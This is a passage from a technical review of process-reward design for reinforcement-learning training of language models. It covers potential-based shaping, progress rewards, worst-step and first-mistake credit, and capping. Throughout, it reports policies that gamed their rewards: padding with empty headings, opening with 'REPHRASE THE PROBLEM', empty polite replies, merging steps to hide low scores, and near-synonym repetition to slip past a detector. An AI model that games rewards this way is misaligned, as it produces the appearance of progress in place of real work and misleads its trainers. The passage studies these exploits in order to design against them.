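Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. They read out the model's answer before the code runs and again after the model has reasoned about the result. Each answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing, and the process reward is the second score minus the first. They treat the correctness of the read-out answer as a potential, but call the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee" because they normalize the differences across a group of sampled solutions, apply the result to the whole solution instead of to single steps, and use a read-out answer that only approximates the value of the state.

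The difference also does not meet the terminal condition, because it measures only the change in score from before the code to after it, and the potential is never subtracted at the end. A solution that is wrong before the code and right afterwards earns 2, while one that is right throughout earns 0. Taken alone, the process reward therefore favours a wrong first guess. Feng and colleagues also set this reward to zero when the difference is negative and leave the final-answer reward to penalise the error. The bicycle's bonus has the same asymmetry, although a solution that uses the tool once cannot collect the process reward repeatedly. The process reward has a weight of only 0.15, against 1 for the final answer, which limits these effects. When Feng and colleagues replaced the difference with the sum of the two scores, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. This is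 evidence that differences work better than sums, but it does not test whether they preserve the optimal policy.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, train models to write proofs in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. Every tactic in a valid proof earns 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error earn −0.05 and the rest earn −0.1. Kim and Yun also describe an ideal potential, based on the probability that a partial proof will become a valid one. They call this a "normative model" that suggests what a good reward looks like, and claim no formal guarantee.

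Kim and Yun show that, for any single proof, they can write the rewards as potential differences by setting the final potential to zero and working backwards. This is correct, but the invariance theorem requires each state to have one potential, whatever the policy writes next. In their construction, the theorem to be proved has a potential of −5 if the valid proof has five tactics and −10 if it has ten. They also weight each tactic by its own reward instead of its return-to-go, whereas the invariance theorem concerns returns. When they tried a version based on returns, it proved 57.5% of the problems in the MiniF2F benchmark within 64 attempts each, against 59.2% for their own method.

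Wu and colleagues use potential-based shaping more literally, to build a control process reward that preserves the outcome-optimal actions. Their main test environment is small enough that they can compute the optimal policy exactly.

Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to length. Their model predicts how much text is still to come at each token, on a scale from almost −1 (a long way to go) to 0 (finished). They propose using this prediction as a potential, with a value of zero at the end of the text. Each token then earns a reward for how much closer it brings the text to its end, but these rewards add the same total to every output for a given prompt. A direct length penalty changes what the policy optimizes.

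Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy this way, and they note that the guarantee requires the same discount factor in the shaping reward and the return. Their predictions use a discount factor below 1, while Gao and colleagues' objective has no discounting, so combining the two would leave an extra reward of $-(1-\gamma)\Phi$ at each intermediate token. Since $\Phi$ is negative, this reward is positive, and the policy would gain by writing more.

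## The view that the step reward should be redefined: progress, worst step and first mistake

Clip, Delta and potential-based shaping all keep the PRM's scores and change only how rewards are calculated from them. Other researchers think the problem is what a step score measures, or the decision to add scores together. Their best evidence is the filler line that scores 0.93 because the solution is still on course after it. If useless steps could not earn reward, there would be no incentive to write them.

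### Progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step for its *progress*, the change it makes in the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate that chance under a *prover*, a second policy that completes the solution from any prefix. If $V^\mu(p_k)$ is the probability that the prover $\mu$ reaches the right answer from the prefix after step $k$, the progress of that step is

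$$A^\mu_k = V^\mu(p_k) - V^\mu(p_{k-1})$$

This is a forward difference of estimated success. An empty heading therefore earns about 0, however good the solution is so far.

Setlur and colleagues reject the common idea that a process reward should grade the mathematical correctness of each step. They argue that a model may have to write simple, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer, and that reaching it is what matters.

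They use a search example to show how progress differs from the chance of success. From one prefix the chance of success is 0.60, and the two best next steps lead to 0.70 and 0.55. From another prefix the chance is 0.30, and the best next step leads to 0.50. A search that keeps the two steps with the highest chances keeps the step to 0.55, which lowered the chance by 0.05, and drops the step to 0.50, which raised it by 0.20. This happens because the chance of success after a step depends partly on how good the prefix already was.

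In training, each step gets the weight

$$Q^\pi_k + \alpha\, A^\mu_k$$

where $Q^\pi_k$ is the policy's own chance of success after step $k$, the quantity that the success reward measures. The second term contains only the step's own progress. The objective treats the prefixes as given, by averaging over those that the previous version of the policy visited, so a step gets no credit for progress that later steps make. (If it did, the differences would telescope to the prover's last estimate minus an earlier one, and the effect on the optimal policy would depend on that last estimate.)

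Rewarding progress has a clear practical advantage over rewarding the chance of success itself. When Setlur and colleagues replaced progress, $A^\mu_k$, with the chance of success, $V^\mu(p_k)$, the policy learned in several training runs to open its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The line earned a high reward every time, for the same reason that empty headings scored high in Gao and colleagues' run.

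In theory, progress and raw estimates should have led to the same result. $V^\mu(p_{k-1})$ does not depend on step $k$, so subtracting it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and credit progress with less noisy updates. Training samples only a few steps from each prefix, so if nearly every step has a raw estimate close to 1, any step the policy happens to sample gets a large boost. Their case for progress is therefore about noise, at least when a step's weight includes only its own process reward.

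### Why the prover should not be the policy

The obvious prover is the policy itself, but Setlur and colleagues show that this adds nothing. With $\mu = \pi$, the weight on a step becomes

$$Q^\pi_k + \alpha\,(Q^\pi_k - V^\pi(p_{k-1})) = (1+\alpha)\,Q^\pi_k - \alpha\, V^\pi(p_{k-1})$$

The last term is again a baseline. The rest is the update from the success reward alone, multiplied by $1+\alpha$, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. A better estimate of the policy's chances of success could still reduce noise, but it would not change the direction of training.

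A prover that almost always fails or almost always succeeds does not help either, because its chance of success stays near 0 or near 1 whatever the step. Suppose a prover samples $K$ solutions from the policy and succeeds if any of them is right, and a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2. With $K = 4$, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, a gain of 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the policy itself. With $K = 32$, it rises from 0.966 to 0.999, a gain of only 0.03.

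Setlur and colleagues turn this into a theorem about one small update in an idealized setting, where every chance of success is known exactly. The improvement in the policy is at least roughly proportional to

$$\operatorname{Var}(A^\mu) + \mathbb{E}\left[A^\mu A^\pi\right]$$

where both terms average over the steps that the policy might write next. The first is large when the prover distinguishes sharply between those steps. The second is negative when the prover prefers steps that hurt the policy's own chances. (The last line of the printed proof subtracts the second term, but the derivation and the surrounding argument add it.) A good prover therefore separates the policy's steps well without disagreeing too much about which are good. It doesn't have to be stronger than the policy.

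A toy task supports this. The policy had to produce a hidden run of five numbers within a sequence of ten, and was rewarded only if the whole run appeared. A single parameter set the strength of each prover, and the policy started at a strength of 5. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. With a prover of strength 10, the policy reached perfect accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on the success reward alone was ineffective.

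### Results with progress rewards

For the main experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on MATH. They first trained a separate model to predict the prover's chance of success, using more than 300,000 prefixes and 20 sampled completions for each. The smaller policy improved by 11% over its starting point and the larger by 15%. Both ended more than 7% ahead of the same models trained on outcome rewards alone, and they reached a given accuracy about six times faster.

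The most striking support for the theory is that the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, even though both overtook it within a few updates. A method that taught the policy to imitate the prover would have held the larger model back. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration. The success reward lowers the probability of every step in a wrong solution equally, while a progress reward can raise the probability of a good step that came before a bad one.

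The experiment is weaker evidence about padding, because training used a very low learning rate and limited answers to 512 tokens, the same limit that may have protected the policy that Wang and colleagues trained on summed scores. A policy still learned the rephrasing exploit, presumably under the same limit, and progress rewards did prevent that useless step. The experiment did not test progress rewards in a long run with thousands of tokens per answer. They also depend on a frozen prover model, whose estimates may become inaccurate as the policy's text changes.

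### The worst step

Cheng and colleagues change how step scores are combined, not what each score means. When developers use a PRM to choose the best of several finished solutions, they commonly rank the solutions by their lowest step score, because one wrong step can ruin an argument. Cheng and colleagues argue that training should use the same objective and maximize the expected minimum of the step scores instead of their sum.

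A standard training program adds rewards, so they transform each score in a way that makes the sum come out close to the minimum:

$$r^*_k = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_k$$

The fraction is a *softmax* weight. The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the lowest score dominates.

Let $w$ be the worst step. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-r_w/T}$ turns every term into $e^{-(r_j - r_w)/T}$. This equals 1 for the worst step and shrinks to zero for all others as $T$ approaches zero. In the limit, the worst step keeps its score as its reward and every other step earns 0. The return-to-go from step $k$ includes the worst step only if it is still to come or is step $k$ itself, so

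$$G_k = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } k \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } k > w \end{cases}$$

The table applies this to the five scores used earlier, both in the limit and at $T = 0.1$, the value Cheng and colleagues used in training.

| Step | Step score | Reward at $T=0.1$ | Return-to-go at $T=0.1$ | Return-to-go as $T \to 0$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.325 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.323 | 0.3 |
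| 3 | 0.3 | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 |

The bad third step gets more weight than the two better steps after it, which seems backwards. The rule makes more sense when scores can be negative, as those from Cheng and colleagues' PRM are for incorrect steps. If the same five scores were rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the third would be −0.4. The first three steps would then each have a return-to-go of −0.4 and the last two 0, so training would discourage the mistake and the steps leading to it without affecting the later ones.

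An exact minimum cannot rise when the policy adds a step, so it meets both the ceiling and the condition on length. The softmax version meets them only approximately. With scores from 0 to 1, adding forty filler steps, each scored 0.95, raises this solution's return from 0.325 to 0.358. With scores from −1 to 1, this increase almost disappears.

Cheng and colleagues trained three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. They took the best checkpoint from each run and reported its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows runs in which the policy received the transformed step scores on every problem but the success reward on only a tenth of them.

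| Model | Before training | Success reward alone | Step scores alone (minimum) | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had dropped to about 30%, below where it began. Adding the success reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum score, training remained stable past step 200, and runs that used step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as runs that used the success reward to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

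The gap between 53.3% and 48.3% is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two rewards 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three rewards average between 45.3% and 46.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the combined reward still leads when AMC23 is excluded.

### How policies exploited the step scores

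Taking the minimum step reward delayed exploitation but did not end it. In the run with step scores alone, the process reward kept rising from training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run without the success reward. They sort the exploits into three types with different causes.

In the first type, the policy thinks about the problem without solving it. One sample answer to a trigonometry problem has seven headed steps that describe which identities to use but compute nothing. Summing the step scores encourages this because planning steps score well and calculations sometimes contain errors. In a problem about rotating a complex number, summing raised the probability of the three planning steps and lowered that of the incorrect calculations, so the policy learned to stop after the plan. Training on the minimum score instead lowered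 the probability of every step, with the largest drop at the first incorrect one.

In the second type, the policy writes its whole answer as a single step. This happened because the baseline subtracted from each step's reward the average reward per step in other answers to the same question. Of two answers with the same total reward, the one with more steps therefore lost more. This is not a true baseline, because the amount subtracted depends on how many more steps the policy writes. The PRM treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline computed per token and divided by the maximum answer length.

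In the third type, the reply is empty or irrelevant, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it scores a polite phrase as correct even if nothing follows. This happened at step 270, and Cheng and colleagues consider it inevitable with PRMs of this design. Using the minimum probably strengthens the incentive for such replies, since further steps can lower the score but never raise it. Their remedy is the success reward, which an empty reply cannot earn, and the runs that included it on a tenth of the problems stayed stable.

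That remedy also has limits. Repetitive answers that passed the answer checker caused the collapse in a run that combined the success reward with a doubled process reward. Cheng and colleagues tried marking such answers as wrong, but the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector missed.

### The first mistake

If one wrong step decides the value of a solution, finding that step may be enough. *Cliff* replaces the PRM with a general-purpose language model, the *teacher*, which looks for the first mistake in each wrong solution. *Cliff* argues that steps built on a false premise reveal little, so the teacher need not judge them.

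The method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several solutions to a question and weights each one by how its reward compares with the group's average. The teacher first solves the problem itself. If a program confirms its answer, the teacher judges the sampled solutions with its own as a reference. If not, training falls back on ordinary GRPO for that question. For each solution $i$ and token position $j$, with the first mistake starting at position $m_i$, the weight is

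$$A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} A_{\text{cor}} - b & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda A_{\text{cor}} - b & \text{if it is wrong and } j < m_i \\ A_{\text{inc}} - b & \text{if it is wrong and } j \ge m_i \end{cases}$$

Here $A_{\text{cor}}$ and $A_{\text{inc}}$ are the weights that GRPO gives to right and wrong solutions, $\lambda$ sets the credit for sound work in a wrong solution, and $b$ makes the weights average zero over all tokens in the group.

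Suppose half the solutions to a question are right, all have the same length, and each wrong one makes its first mistake halfway through. GRPO gives every token in a right solution a weight of 1 and every token in a wrong one −1. With $\lambda = 0$, the offset $b$ is 0.25, so the weights are 0.75 for tokens in right solutions, −0.25 for tokens before the mistake in wrong ones, and −1.25 for the remaining tokens. Wrong solutions still lose probability, but mostly after the mistake.

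The two conditions against exploitation through length both limit $\lambda$. Right solutions always outrank wrong ones if $\lambda$ is less than the average length of a right solution divided by the maximum length, a ratio of about 0.3 in practice. The policy cannot gain by stretching the sound part of a wrong solution if $\lambda \le b / A_{\text{cor}}$. Since $b$ was about 0.05 in practice, this second limit is little more than zero.

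At $\lambda = 0$, the second limit holds only when $b$ is not negative. When correct solutions are shorter than the faulty parts of wrong ones, $b$ is negative, and correct tokens in wrong solutions get a small positive weight. The group's combined weights then push towards shorter answers, so *Cliff* does not treat this case as a risk.

Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model are consistent with the analysis. With $\lambda = 0$, answers averaged 1,506 tokens and accuracy averaged 65.7% across four mathematics benchmarks. With $\lambda = 1$, answers grew to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell to 64.0%. With plain GRPO, answers averaged 1,279 tokens and accuracy was 61.7%.

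The method treats every token of an answer that reaches the maximum length as wrong. Otherwise, a teacher might find no mistake in reasoning that does not finish, and so reward the policy for not finishing.

The method depends on the teacher correctly locating the first mistake. On 100 solutions that human experts had checked, three teachers given a correct reference solution each judged 91 to 93 correctly. On average, the strongest placed the first mistake about one sentence away from the experts' choice, and the two open models placed it three to four sentences away. Given a wrong reference solution, the teachers judged only 51 to 81 correctly, so the method checks the teacher's answer first.

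Across 12 combinations of policy, teacher and subject (mathematics or programming), the reported relative gain averages 7% over GRPO and 15% over on-policy distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's token probabilities on the model's own answers. In absolute terms, accuracy is 1.1 to 4.0 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

In a control run, the teacher judged only whether each solution was right, and every token received the same weight. Compared with this control, locating the first mistake added 1.0 to 3.4 points in mathematics. In programming it added at most 1.2 points, and in one case nothing. The benefit of the first-mistake rule is therefore fairly clear in mathematics but doubtful in programming. The method also loses part of the appeal of PRMs, because it works best on problems with known answers that the teacher can solve.

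### Conditional reward modeling

*Linking Process to Outcome* describes a PRM that learns to predict the first mistake as a probability. For each step $k$, the model estimates $h_k$, the chance that the solution goes irreparably wrong at that step given that it was sound until then. The step's reward is $\log(1 - h_k)$. The chance that the whole solution is right is the product of the separate chances of getting through each step:

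$$S_K = \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1 - h_k), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log(1 - h_k) = \log S_K$$

The step rewards therefore add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the final answer is right. Each one is a forward difference of $\log S_k$, and the paper derives it starting from potential-based shaping, although the final potential is not zero. In effect, the method divides an outcome reward among the steps that raised or lowered it.

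As under Clip, no step can earn more than 0, so padding cannot raise the return. A harmless filler step earns 0, and a step that risks a mistake earns less. The form of the reward does not rule out the empty reply, which is penalized only if the model has learned to assign a high $h_k$ to an answer that makes no progress.

The policy did not find such an exploit in the reported runs. Its text did not become repetitive as it had under ordinary step scores, and accuracy held up without any success reward. Phrases such as "let's check" became more frequent as accuracy rose.

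The same experiments also compared conditional rewards with the minimum rule. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Averaged over the five benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used, conditional rewards alone reached 53.6%, the success reward alone 49.1% and the minimum alone 48.0%. Cheng and colleagues had found the minimum slightly ahead of the success reward, so the two are probably about equal. Much of the lead of conditional rewards comes from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where they scored 43.3%. With the success reward added, the score was 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

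## Does capping at zero keep the optimal policy?

Capping at zero does not keep the optimal policy. Clip subtracts reward for every step that scores below the threshold and never adds it back, so it lowers the returns of different solutions to the same question by different amounts.

The *shortfall* of a step is the amount by which its score falls below the threshold, or 0 if it does not. The capped reward is minus the shortfall, so the return of a solution, before the KL penalty, is

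$$\lambda \cdot \text{Correct}(s) - \alpha D(s), \qquad D(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(\eta - r_k,\; 0)$$

For text, a step reward is potential-based shaping only if it adds up to the same total for every complete solution to a question. The total shortfall $D(s)$ depends on every step. With a threshold of 0.5, a solution whose four steps each score 0.95 has a total shortfall of 0, while the earlier five-step example, with its one bad step, has 0.2. To make the totals equal, a developer would have to add the whole shortfall back at the last step, which Clip does not do. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, make the same point about reward functions written by a language model for simple games. These may include penalties for making no progress, which are not guaranteed to keep the optimal policy unless they have the potential-based form.

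Each step can add at most $\eta$ to the total shortfall, so a solution of $K$ steps can fall short by up to $\eta K$, which has no upper limit as $K$ grows. With $\eta = 0.5$ and the coefficients Gao and colleagues used, ten steps scored 0 cancel the entire reward for a right answer.

### A worse approach with a higher return

Suppose a model has two approaches to a type of problem. Approach A takes ten steps, each scored 0.4, and succeeds 50% of the time. Approach B succeeds 40% of the time, and each of its steps scores at least 0.5.

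| | Chance of success | Expected success reward | Capped rewards | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach A | 50% | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Approach B | 40% | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

A is better under the success reward alone, but B is better under Clip, so a policy that maximizes the return under Clip loses ten percentage points of accuracy.

One objection is that writing text involves no external randomness. A policy that could represent any distribution over solutions would answer every question correctly, so it would not have to choose between a 50% and a 40% chance. Clip does much less harm to such a policy. A correct answer written as a single step earns 5 and loses at most 0.5, so the optimal policy is still always correct. Clip still violates policy invariance, because it makes correct solutions with a larger shortfall than necessary suboptimal, but it does not reduce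 accuracy.

A real model has one set of parameters for all questions, and its policy can't depend on which attempts will succeed, so choices like the one between A and B do arise. Potential-based shaping still keeps the optimal policy, because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

The ranking can reverse even if every PRM score equals the policy's true chance of success. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on the PRM scoring A's steps at 0.4 when A succeeds half the time. Suppose a careful approach takes ten steps and succeeds 45% of the time, and its outcome stays uncertain until the last step. Its first nine steps score 0.45 and get a penalty of 0.05 each. The finished solution scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average penalty on the last step is 0.275. The expected return is 2.25 − 0.45 − 0.275, or about 1.53. A one-step guess that succeeds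 40% of the time has an expected return of 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. The guess has the higher return because it takes fewer steps while its outcome is uncertain.

The labels that Gao and colleagues used make such reversals rarer. A PRM that has learned the any-of-eight rule perfectly gives a score below 0.5 only if the completer's chance of success from that prefix is below about 8%. A threshold of 0.5 therefore mostly penalizes prefixes from which a 7-billion-parameter completer rarely succeeds, so the distortion should fall mainly on hard questions.

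### When the distortion vanishes

The possible loss of accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let $p^*$ be the success rate of the most accurate policy that the model can represent, and $D^*$ its average total shortfall. Let $p_c$ and $D_c$ be the same quantities for the policy with the highest return under Clip. Since that policy's return is at least as high,

$$\lambda p_c - \alpha D_c \;\ge\; \lambda p^* - \alpha D^*$$

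Rearranging, and using the fact that $D_c$ cannot be negative, gives

$$p^* - p_c \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\,(D^* - D_c) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha D^*}{\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\,\eta\,K^*}{\lambda}$$

where $K^*$ is the average number of steps that the most accurate policy writes. If all of that policy's steps clear the threshold, $D^*$ is 0 and Clip costs no accuracy at the optimum. Otherwise the limit grows with the threshold, the coefficient on the process reward and the length of the solutions. The table shows the largest possible loss, in percentage points, if every step of the most accurate policy scores 0.4, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$.

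| Threshold | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The actual loss can come close to these figures. In the example above, an approach with no penalized steps that succeeded only 31% of the time would still score higher than A (1.55 versus 1.5).

The condition for no distortion is hard to meet because it covers the policy's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. If the PRM is accurate, a low score on the last step of a wrong solution is harmless, since it only widens the gap between right and wrong answers. Low scores on the earlier steps, however, bias the choice between approaches.

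They also make giving up worthwhile. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem in ten steps that each score 0.4, trying has an expected return of 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. A single polite sentence that scores above the threshold has a return of 0. With these numbers, trying is better than giving up only if the chance of success is above 20%.

Under the KL penalty, Clip also changes the relative odds of correct solutions, even when the best solutions have no shortfall. With $\beta = 0.1$, if two correct solutions are equally likely under the reference policy, one with a total shortfall of 0.2 becomes about 7 times less likely than one with no shortfall.

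A developer can shrink the distortion by lowering $\alpha$, and remove it by reducing $\alpha$ to zero by the end of training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested such a schedule with a different process reward, on a model that edits video by calling tools. With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. When the weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, the model scored 0.568 on three of the task types, about the same as the 0.559 from training on the outcome alone. On a fourth type, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training. These results support using process rewards early and dropping them later, though the experiment did not use a cap.

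### Merging steps to hide low scores

The policy can also change the number of steps in an approach, because it decides where each step ends. If it writes the ten steps of approach A as one long step, and the PRM scores that step 0.4, the total penalty is 0.1 instead of 1.0. The text and the chance of success are the same, but the expected return rises from 1.5 to 2.4, which is more than B's.

This holds for any solution. Take a fixed text and consider all the ways to divide it into steps. The PRM scores the prefix at each boundary, and the last prefix is always the complete solution, so its score counts in every division. Each additional boundary adds a reward of 0 or less. A single step therefore has the highest return of all divisions, and others can tie with it only if they add no boundary where the score falls below the threshold. (The argument assumes that the PRM's score for a prefix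 does not depend on where the earlier boundaries are.)

In the earlier five-step example, merging the third and fourth steps removes the only penalty, because the PRM never scores the prefix that ends in the mistake. The mistake stays in the text, so the policy can avoid the penalty by changing its formatting, without reasoning any better.

How easily it can do so depends on how the text is divided into steps. Gao and colleagues list rule-based detectors, strict output formats and special tokens, all of which depend on what the policy writes. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes splitting the solution with a heuristic outside the policy, for example at tokens where the model was very uncertain what to write next. The policy can't move these boundaries by leaving out a blank line, but it could still influence them by writing more predictable text.

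The KL penalty also limits merging. Suppose the reference model omits a boundary 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy omits it less than 3% of the time if keeping it would lower the reward by 0.1, and about 60% of the time if keeping it would lower the reward by the maximum of 0.5. Merging should therefore appear first around the worst steps, which are the most important ones for a process reward to catch.

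### What the cap does achieve

Clip removes the reward for padding, at any length and with any PRM. It also removes the reward for splitting one step into many.

Padding can still help indirectly. If a confident but empty sentence raises the PRM's scores for the prefixes after it from 0.4 to 0.5, it reduces the penalty by 0.1 at every later step. Clip also doesn't penalize padding that scores above the threshold, so it wouldn't train a policy that already writes empty headings to stop.

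### Policies that changed their step counts

Whether a policy would learn to merge steps has to be tested by experiment. In training runs with other process rewards, policies have changed their number of steps in the direction that the reward formula scores higher.

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to put each step between a pair of tags. When the reward included the step average (the fraction of steps that their PRM marked correct), the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80. By training step 270, it used 39 steps for the same problem. Adding correct steps raises the average even if the number of mistakes stays the same. With two wrong steps, the average is 89% for a 19-step solution and 95% for a 39-step one.

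A second reward produced the opposite behaviour. It gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution, then standardized these values across all steps of all sampled solutions. Without a penalty to prevent it, the policy put its whole solution into one pair of tags. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step receives the full reward of 1, while several steps each receive a fraction of it.

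The standardization probably contributed, because it subtracts the average reward from each step. Suppose one solution has a single correct step worth 1, and another has four correct steps worth 0.25 each. The average over the five steps is 0.4. After the subtraction, the one-step solution totals 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the four-step solution totals 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, although both are correct. Cheng and colleagues traced their one-step answers to a similar bias.

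The evidence closest to Clip comes from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026). They trained a PRM without human labels or known answers, using the probability that a language model assigns to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. They then trained policies with the minimum rule of Cheng and colleagues. Under this rule, as under Clip, adding a step cannot raise the return.

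For the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, the way in which the policy exploited the reward depended on the PRM:

| Training of the PRM | What the policy learned to write |
| --- | --- |
| Human step labels | Empty or very short replies, from about iteration 30 |
| Unsupervised | One correct opening step and then nothing, from about iteration 100 |
| Supervised, on the unsupervised PRM's labels | The complete solution as one long step |

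In one reply of the second kind, to a question about a parabola, the policy wrote that it would start from the two given points and then stopped. The PRM scored this 0.98. The long single steps appeared even though the prompt asked the policy to separate steps with blank lines. The analysis of Clip predicts this merging. It is not inevitable, however, since the mathematics-specialized Qwen2.5 models finished training with the unsupervised PRM and showed no sign of exploitation.

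The policies in these runs received either no success reward or one on only a tenth of the problems, whereas Gao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for every right answer. An unfinished one-step reply loses that reward, so it should be rare under Clip except on problems that the policy almost never solves. A complete solution written as one step is the more likely failure because it loses nothing.

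The KL coefficient was also 0.001 in these runs and in those of Rahman and colleagues, compared with 0.1 in those of Gao and colleagues. The reward scales differ, so the coefficients are not directly comparable, but the KL penalty probably discouraged unusual formatting much less at 0.001.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tested Clip itself. Gao and colleagues plot the number of steps during training for the success reward, the outcome reward and raw step scores, but not for Clip. They also do not report their threshold.

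Before training with Clip, a developer could train a policy on the success reward alone, score its solutions with the PRM and compute the average total shortfall at several thresholds. Multiplying each average by $\alpha/\lambda$ gives approximately the largest loss of accuracy that Clip could cause at the optimum. If the result is a fraction of a percentage point, Clip's failure to preserve the optimal policy hardly matters for that model and set of problems.

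Testing for merging requires training runs that use the same model, PRM and threshold, and that record the number of steps, tokens per step and accuracy. In one run the policy would mark its own steps, and in another an outside program would divide the text at fixed intervals. If merging is the problem, the number of steps in the first run should fall while the total length stays about the same. If the policy is avoiding difficult work, the total length and the accuracy on hard questions should fall in both runs. Repeating the comparison with KL coefficients of 0.1 and 0.001 would show how much of Clip's stability comes from the cap and how much from the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

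## Does rewarding differences keep the optimal policy?

Rewarding differences keeps the optimal policy if each step earns its own score minus the previous one and the finished solution has a potential of zero. Keeping the last score, or subtracting in the other direction as Delta does, can change the optimal policy. With Delta, timing matters too, because the update Gao and colleagues derived does not maximize the sum of their rewards.

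### Forward differences

The forward difference gives step $k$ the reward $r_k - r_{k-1}$, where $r_0$ is the PRM's score for the question alone. Over a whole solution these rewards telescope to $r_K - r_0$, so the return before the KL penalty is

$$\lambda \cdot \text{Correct}(s) + \alpha\, r_K - \alpha\, r_0$$

Only the last of the two scores can affect the optimal policy, and it acts as a second, learned outcome reward on top of the success reward. Padding in the middle of a solution adds no reward unless it raises the last score.

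The learned reward can still reverse a choice between two approaches. Suppose approach A succeeds 50% of the time and its finished solutions get an average PRM score of 0.3, while approach B succeeds 40% of the time and averages 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$, and leaving out $r_0$, the expected return is 2.5 + 0.3 = 2.8 for A and 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9 for B, so the policy learns the less accurate approach. If the PRM scored every right solution 1 and every wrong one 0, the return would be 6 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the optimum would not change.

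*Tev* (2026) uses forward differences in this form. It trains agents on long tasks, with a verifier program that checks the results at the end. A separate scorer measures how much of the correct intermediate and final output the agent has produced, and the reward for each step is the change in that measure. The paper deliberately gives up policy invariance because the success reward is the same for a failed attempt that got halfway and one that made no progress. It keeps two weaker properties. The measure equals 1 exactly when the verifier passes the attempt, and any passing attempt outscores any failing one.

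Those properties guarantee the ranking of single attempts but not of policies. Suppose one strategy passes half the time and otherwise earns nothing, while another passes 40% of the time and otherwise earns 0.5. The first averages 0.5 and the second 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the reward favors the strategy that passes less often. This bias does no harm on tasks that the agent never passes, which are the tasks for which *Tev* calls for a finer reward, but it can lower the pass rate on tasks that the agent sometimes passes.

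If the terminal potential is zero, the last step's reward is $-r_{K-1}$ instead of $r_K - r_{K-1}$. This change removes the learned outcome reward and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general method, Generalized Reward Matching, that helps show where Delta differs from this safe form. It gives any bonus in full and subtracts it later. This preserves the optimal policy if every bonus is subtracted exactly once, and never before the step that earns it. If the bonus is the step score, there is no discount, and the delay is one step, the rewards are exactly the forward differences with a terminal potential of zero (and with $r_0$ set to 0).

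Delta breaks both conditions. It never subtracts the first score, which changes the total. It also subtracts the score of step $k+1$ at step $k$, before the policy has written step $k+1$, so the update no longer optimizes the total.

### What Delta's total rewards

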